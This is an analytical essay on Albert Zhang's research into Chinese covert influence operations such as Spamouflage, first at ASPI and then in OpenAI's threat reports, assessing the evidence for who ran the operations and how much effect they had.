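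Most of the accounts had little or no engagement, but the Commonwealth Bank replied to one that had complained about its branches. A business owner with more than 22,000 followers responded to an account with four. Both had evidently seen the posts, but their replies don't show that the posts persuaded anyone.

In the companion article, *China’s cyber interference and transnational crime groups in Southeast Asia*, Zhang and Cave (2023) investigated where the accounts came from. Some had the same profile pictures as accounts advertising Warner International, an illegal gambling site linked to a casino in northern Myanmar. Dozens also shared the same first tweet, in one case a badly translated sentence about irrigating and pruning nectarines. This is good evidence that the two sets of accounts came from the same stock, but it doesn't show who sold or bought them.

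The first article nevertheless called the findings "evidence that the Chinese government is acquiring fake personas" from criminal organisations, directly or through others. The more cautious companion piece called purchases by the security services "conceivable" and said the state and the gambling promoters might simply have used the same contractors. It also noted that Chinese police had investigated and arrested people connected with the gambling site. This complicates the idea of a partnership, though one branch of the state may buy from people another is pursuing.

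### The US charges and Meta's findings

A week before *Gaming public opinion* came out, US prosecutors unsealed charges against 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. The US Department of Justice alleged that a police task force, the 912 Special Project Working Group, operated as a troll farm against Chinese dissidents. The officers were charged with conspiracy to transmit interstate threats and conspiracy to commit interstate harassment, according to the announcement reproduced by HSToday. Reports of 40 officers combine this case with a separate one involving a US telecommunications company, according to Lawfare.

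The charges support ASPI's broader claim that Chinese police run fake accounts aimed at people abroad, but not the Yancheng claim, because the officers allegedly worked with the ministry's bureau in Beijing. The charges remain allegations, and a trial was unlikely because prosecutors believed that all the defendants were in China. ASPI soon treated the matter as settled. The Strategist article called the complaint a "definitive public attribution", and in July Zhang and Cave wrote "we know" that the ministry was one of the main agencies involved, linking to the department's announcement.

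In August, Meta published evidence that bears more directly on Spamouflage. The Hill's *Meta says it disrupted ‘largest known cross-platform’ China-linked disinformation campaign* reported that the company had removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 pages, 15 groups and 15 Instagram accounts, and had found the network on more than 50 platforms and forums. Ben Nimmo, who led Meta's threat intelligence work, said in DW's *Meta uncovers world's 'largest' spam campaign to boost China* that his team had linked the network to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". Meta can see technical data that ASPI can't, so this is the best independent support for the police connection, though it doesn't show that the ministry ordered the campaign.

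Meta listed Australia among the targets, and the operators were spread across China, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook deletes thousands of accounts, citing Chinese troll army ‘covert operation’*. That fits ASPI's finding of posts from several cities and the "XX" in the spreadsheet's title. But neither Meta's announcement nor the US charges established that Yancheng's police were involved, that Qi An Xin helped, or that anyone in the Chinese government bought accounts from a casino.

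### Were the operations "increasingly effective"?

*Gaming public opinion* begins by claiming that the CCP's covert operations had become more frequent, more sophisticated and "increasingly effective". Its appendix gives reason to doubt that they had become more effective, as the entries for 2022 in a table of earlier operations include "ultimately low impact", "limited engagement" and "very little engagement". Nimmo likewise called Spamouflage the largest known covert influence operation in the world, "though unsuccessful".

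Zhang and colleagues cited Qi An Xin's foreign sales as evidence of the campaign's impact. The company won a 70 million yuan contract in an unnamed country in December 2021, and a subsidiary won one worth about US$20 million nearly a year later. But the first contract came two months before Pangu Lab's report and the peak in Honey Badger posts. There is no evidence that either customer had seen the campaign or that it influenced either purchase.

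They also found that accounts posing as Australians in late 2022 drew more genuine engagement than earlier Spamouflage accounts, which had drawn very little. In July 2023, Zhang and Cave still found little or no engagement for most accounts.

The case is stronger for operations that don't need to persuade anyone. When Zhang and Cave searched YouTube for ASPI's name in Mandarin, accounts linked to the campaign had posted 35 of the top 50 results. Someone looking for the institute would have had trouble avoiding these videos, however few likes they had. Zhang and colleagues also argued that researchers in this field often misunderstand what an operation is for and so measure the wrong effect.

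Harassment is the clearest example. The network sent threats and sexual abuse to women of Asian descent who reported on China from Western countries, and many of them later cut back their online presence or wrote about the distress this caused. A threat can frighten its target even if nobody else reads it, so low engagement isn't evidence that this part of the campaign failed. But the report doesn't give the number of women who withdrew or compare years, so even here its evidence doesn't support the word "increasingly".

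## Generative AI and the move to OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

Zhang wrote about AI well before he joined OpenAI. *New rules in the spy game* (2021) urged national security agencies to improve their analysis with machine learning and open-source data, meaning information that anyone can lawfully collect. *Balancing the risks and rewards of AI* (November 2023) argued that policymakers, intelligence agencies, industry, civil society and researchers had to work together to balance innovation against safety. Open Forum names only Zhang as the author of both articles, so he probably wrote them alone, but it also names only him for *Mapping the disinformation war*, which had three authors.

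### Taiwan's election

Taiwan elected a president and a legislature on 13 January 2024. Five days later The Strategist published ASPI's findings on attempts to manipulate voters, in an article that Open Forum also credits to Zhang. The article described two actors based in China, Spamouflage and a smaller network that had previously focused on India. Both mainly attacked the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP).

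Spamouflage accounts accused the DPP's presidential candidate, Lai Ching-te, and his running mate of secretly agreeing to buy NT$2 trillion (about US$65 billion) of American weapons. Zhang found no authoritative report of such a deal. The accounts also harassed a DPP legislator, Lin Ching-yi, with claims that she had used men to get ahead. From 2 January they promoted "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen", a 318-page document that accused the outgoing president of corruption and promiscuity. Spamouflage channels posted at least 490 YouTube videos about it between 4 and 10 January, before YouTube suspended all the channels.

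Some of these videos used AI. At least one appeared to have a photorealistic talking avatar made with software from D-ID, a US company. Another seemed to come from Weta365, an app made by the Chinese company Mobvoi. Because Mobvoi's website showed Chinese police using the app for training videos, Zhang suggested that the company might be cooperating more deeply with the security services. This is weak evidence, since the police may simply have been customers.

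Zhang concluded that the CCP was using AI-generated content as "a cornerstone" of its influence operations, but two identified videos are not enough evidence for that on their own. His better evidence was a separate China-based network on YouTube, which ASPI had found in late 2023. Its channels used AI voiceovers to argue, for example, that China was winning the technology war with the United States. They had drawn almost 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Zhang worried that Spamouflage might reach similar audiences with similar methods.

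The India-focused network relied on forgery. On 17 December an anonymous user of BreachForums, a hacking forum, posted supposedly leaked Taiwanese government documents. According to one, Taiwan's military intelligence had paid for a podcast. On 7 January another anonymous user posted a DNA test that purported to show Lai had an illegitimate child. Zhang agreed with Radio Free Asia's fact-checkers that the test was probably fake, because its figures didn't line up in their columns and it gave no conclusion. Inauthentic accounts mentioned the supposed son nearly 20,000 times, more than 13,000 of them on the day before the vote. Those figures don't show how many people saw the posts. Zhang considered this actor the more sophisticated of the two, although nothing he described would have required AI.

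Zhang judged that the operations probably had minimal impact. Lai won, and although the DPP lost its majority in the legislature, Zhang thought domestic policy and the cost of living were more likely causes than propaganda. He mainly credited Taiwan's civil society groups, which check facts and investigate suspicious accounts, with limiting the damage. They may well have helped, but if few real people saw the posts, the campaign would have failed in a less prepared country too. Zhang acknowledged that effectiveness was hard to assess and that researchers needed more evidence on what Taiwanese voters had thought before the election.

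This uncertainty also affects his warning to other democracies. Zhang expected the CCP to repeat and improve its tactics in more divided electorates, and said India, Indonesia, the UK and the US should work more closely with Taiwan. The case was strongest for India, because accounts that attacked Lai were also posing as Indians and criticising the Indian government, mostly to audiences in the north-eastern state of Manipur.

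Zhang argued that D-ID and similar AI companies should vet their customers more rigorously, or that governments should consider making them liable for defamation or for facilitating electoral interference. He also urged OpenAI to publish reports on malicious actors who misused its products, as social media platforms already did. OpenAI began doing so the following month, though there is no evidence that the article prompted this. Zhang soon helped write such reports.

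### Persuasive technologies in China

Zhang's last large project at ASPI was *Persuasive Technologies in China* (Zhang, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), published in November 2024. It looked beyond current propaganda to products that might shape opinion in future. ASPI listed the authors in its newsletter as Daria Impiombato, Nathan Attrill, Zhang, Fergus Ryan and Bethany Allen, so there is little reason to call Zhang the lead author.

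Zhang and colleagues defined a persuasive technology as any digital system that shapes attitudes and behaviour by exploiting people's physical and mental reactions or vulnerabilities. Their examples were generative AI, neurotechnology (such as devices that connect a brain to a computer) and immersive products such as virtual-reality headsets. A social media feed learns, at least initially, from what people consciously choose to watch. They argued that the newer systems could respond more directly to bodily and emotional reactions, and so steer people without their full awareness.

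The paper warned that the CCP could turn commercial products to propaganda, repression or military use, because it requires companies to serve its aims. Midu, for instance, sells generative AI tools that help government and party offices control public opinion. Suishi is developing an online system to detect emotions and respond to them in real time. Goertek, which makes virtual-reality devices, works with military and security bodies. The paper called on governments to regulate such products before they became too widespread to control.

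The definition is broad. An opinion column in the Taipei Times (2024) noted that many everyday apps already try to influence behaviour, for example by encouraging people to keep up a "streak" on Duolingo. A companion article in The Strategist, *It's not too late to regulate persuasive technologies* (2024), acknowledged that most of the case studies concerned uses within China, so the claim that Chinese companies and the party-state might use these products to manipulate people abroad was mostly a forecast. The US State Department's Global Engagement Center, which worked against foreign propaganda, paid for the research.

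### What an investigator sees at OpenAI

At OpenAI, Zhang joined the team of Ben Nimmo, who had led Meta's threat intelligence work when it linked Spamouflage to Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI lists Nimmo as the team's principal investigator. At ASPI, Zhang had to start with public posts and try to trace who wrote them. An investigator at OpenAI can see a user asking ChatGPT to write the posts and what else the user requests, then search for the results online.

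OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a probable Chinese operation it named "Sneer Review". The operation posted a TikTok video falsely accusing Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who had criticised Chinese investment, of appearing in a pornographic film. Outsiders could see 199 comments under the video. OpenAI could also see that the operators had generated 220 comments for the campaign, so the operators had probably written most of the visible ones themselves.

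The same users had ChatGPT draft a performance review of the operation, and the steps it described closely matched what the accounts did on social media. One user claimed to work for China's Propaganda Department, but OpenAI had no independent evidence of this.

Outside researchers can confirm that a post exists, but only OpenAI can confirm that ChatGPT wrote it, so they still have to trust the company. In the Taiwan article, Zhang had complained that researchers lacked access to archives of the networks that platforms removed. OpenAI's reports include screenshots and sometimes lists of headlines or web domains, far less than the full sets of posts that Twitter used to release.

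### Credits and China cases, 2025 to February 2026

Zhang is a named author of all three 2025 reports discussed here. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), published in February, credits Nimmo, Zhang, Matthew Richard and Nathaniel Hartley. The June report lists Zhang second of five authors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), an October update to the June report, lists Zhang last of seven only because the names after Nimmo's are in alphabetical order. The February and June 2026 reports name no individual authors. None of the five reports identifies who worked on which case, so it isn't clear which China cases Zhang investigated.

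The reports rate most influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised. It runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation spreads, not whether it persuades anyone. A Category 1 operation stays on one platform and shows little sign of reaching real people. A Category 2 operation uses several platforms, but there is still little sign that real people picked up its material. A Category 3 operation gets engagement on several platforms, and a Category 4 operation reaches the mainstream media.

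The operation "Sponsored Discontent", from the February 2025 report, was in Category 4. Its operators used ChatGPT to write short comments attacking Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident, and long Spanish articles criticising the United States. News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published the articles, often on the same day. OpenAI noted that it might have attributed the activity to Spamouflage based on the comments alone. The articles, and the Chinese company named in some bylines, suggested a different kind of operation.

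One article was labelled "sponsored", and the operators had asked ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation, so they may have paid for some of their articles to appear in the mainstream media. OpenAI based the rating on the sites' wide readership but couldn't establish how many people read the articles. A high rating can therefore reflect paid placement as well as public interest.

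Sneer Review was harder to rate. Its two TikTok videos had 25,000 likes in total, and OpenAI put it at the low end of Category 3, assuming the likes were real. Most of the comments were fake, so the likes may have been too.

The October 2025 report drew on ASPI's work. It described an operation called "Nine—emdash Line", named after China's claimed boundary in the South China Sea and the long dashes in the operation's AI-generated text. The operation attacked the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, and Hong Kong's pro-democracy activists. ASPI had already identified some of its videos in an earlier operation that resembled Spamouflage. The new operation's accounts also resembled Spamouflage, but OpenAI found no technical link to that network. OpenAI rated the operation Category 2. A Philippine news site independently found some of the accounts on X. They had kept posting after OpenAI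 banned the operators from ChatGPT, a ban that could not remove accounts on other companies' platforms.

#### The police user's reports

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gives the most detailed inside view. OpenAI had banned a user linked to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". In October 2025, this user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

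OpenAI then found that a hashtag from the progress report had appeared on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists. This supports the claim that the campaign happened, but the campaign had almost no audience. The most-viewed YouTube video OpenAI identified had four views.

The user's documents also described a much larger programme of "cyber special operations" against dissidents, with 300 operators in the user's province and equivalent teams elsewhere. OpenAI couldn't verify all of this, and officials reporting on their own work have reason to exaggerate. But one update reported weak results, with fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms (under 0.3%) receiving over 300 shares or comments. It also suggests that somebody in the unit was counting engagement, contrary to Zhang and Wallis's suggestion in 2021 that party bodies cared more about ideological value.

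The case strengthens the evidence that Chinese police run covert influence operations, but it doesn't implicate the Yancheng police. According to the user, the teams mostly ran AI models on their own computers, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Qwen, so OpenAI may see only a small and unrepresentative part of their work.

Another case in the same report is relevant to Zhang's 2024 fear that AI would bring these networks large audiences. A Russian operation generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most viewed had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a small sample, but an existing audience evidently mattered more than the use of AI.

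### The June 2026 report

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. OpenAI scheduled Zhang and Nimmo to discuss the findings in an online talk on 25 June.

In the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, users generated English comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. For example, they asked for comic strips about prices at a grid operator's auction, based on a genuine local news story. Apparently inauthentic accounts then posted the material on X with links to real reporting. The users also targeted Chinese people abroad and asked for insults aimed at the dissident Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li", but the model refused to produce personal attacks on him.

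"Tech and Tariffs" criticised US tariffs and what it portrayed as an American attempt to dominate technology. Its users asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but not Xi Jinping, and for material in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan.

OpenAI judged that both groups, which wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese, "likely" originated in China. It thought the Data Center Bandwagon users probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. Those users had uploaded a document setting out their aims for influencing public opinion. OpenAI didn't name the company or explain how it identified the clients.

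The Tech and Tariffs users had asked for risk assessments of protests, petitions and incidents involving the police, in language that suggested a link to China's public security system. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for paid or coordinated commenters. OpenAI concluded that the users were probably working in the CCP's interests but couldn't establish which institution they belonged to.

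#### False claims about ChatGPT

OpenAI also linked Tech and Tariffs to a set of X accounts that had been claiming since late 2025 that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI called the claims "entirely false". None of these accounts appeared to have posted text generated by ChatGPT, so the investigators had to rely on the kind of public evidence Zhang had used at ASPI. The accounts repeatedly shared posts from the Tech and Tariffs accounts, and once, accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours. This evidence makes a connection likely but is weaker than a match between a prompt and a post.

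OpenAI compared these accusations with the 2022 campaign against Lynas, the rare earths company, citing Zhang's ASPI article. In both cases, inauthentic accounts attacked a private company in an industry that Beijing considered strategic. China's 2021 five-year plan prioritized rare earth materials, and the recommendations for the next plan prioritized AI. But OpenAI noted that China dominates rare earths, whereas the United States leads in AI.

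The comparison makes a commercial or strategic motive plausible, but China's five-year plans cover so many industries that a campaign against almost any large technology company would match one of their priorities. The accounts may also have attacked ChatGPT just because it is a famous American product.

#### Reach and OpenAI's interest

OpenAI rated the activity Category 1 because it stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading. The rating appears in the discussion of Tech and Tariffs and the ChatGPT claims. It fits the data centre campaign less well, because OpenAI says that material appeared on multiple platforms, which would normally mean at least Category 2. Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no engagement.

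OpenAI has a stake in both subjects. It needs data centres, and it benefits if people associate opposition to them with Beijing. It also has a commercial reason to deny that anyone stole its users' data. Zhang had been in a similar position in 2023, when he investigated accounts that impersonated ASPI, his employer at the time.

OpenAI's own wording is a partial answer to this objection. It called the argument over AI and technology policy "a legitimate debate" and acknowledged that the operators were exploiting Americans' existing concerns. It also said the campaign's significance did not lie in any apparent shift in public opinion. It rejected the claims about stolen data outright but didn't call the claims about electricity prices false. Nothing in its evidence suggests that people who oppose data centres are generally foreign agents, or that they are wrong about their electricity bills.

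The company's interest shows more in its choice of subject and its framing. It devoted a separate report to two campaigns that had hardly any audience, and described AI infrastructure as a foundation of American technological leadership and economic growth. A critic of data centres could accept every finding about the accounts and still object to that emphasis. X appears to have independently suspended the accounts that quoted the shared tweet, which gives some support to OpenAI's judgement that they were inauthentic but doesn't show who ran them.
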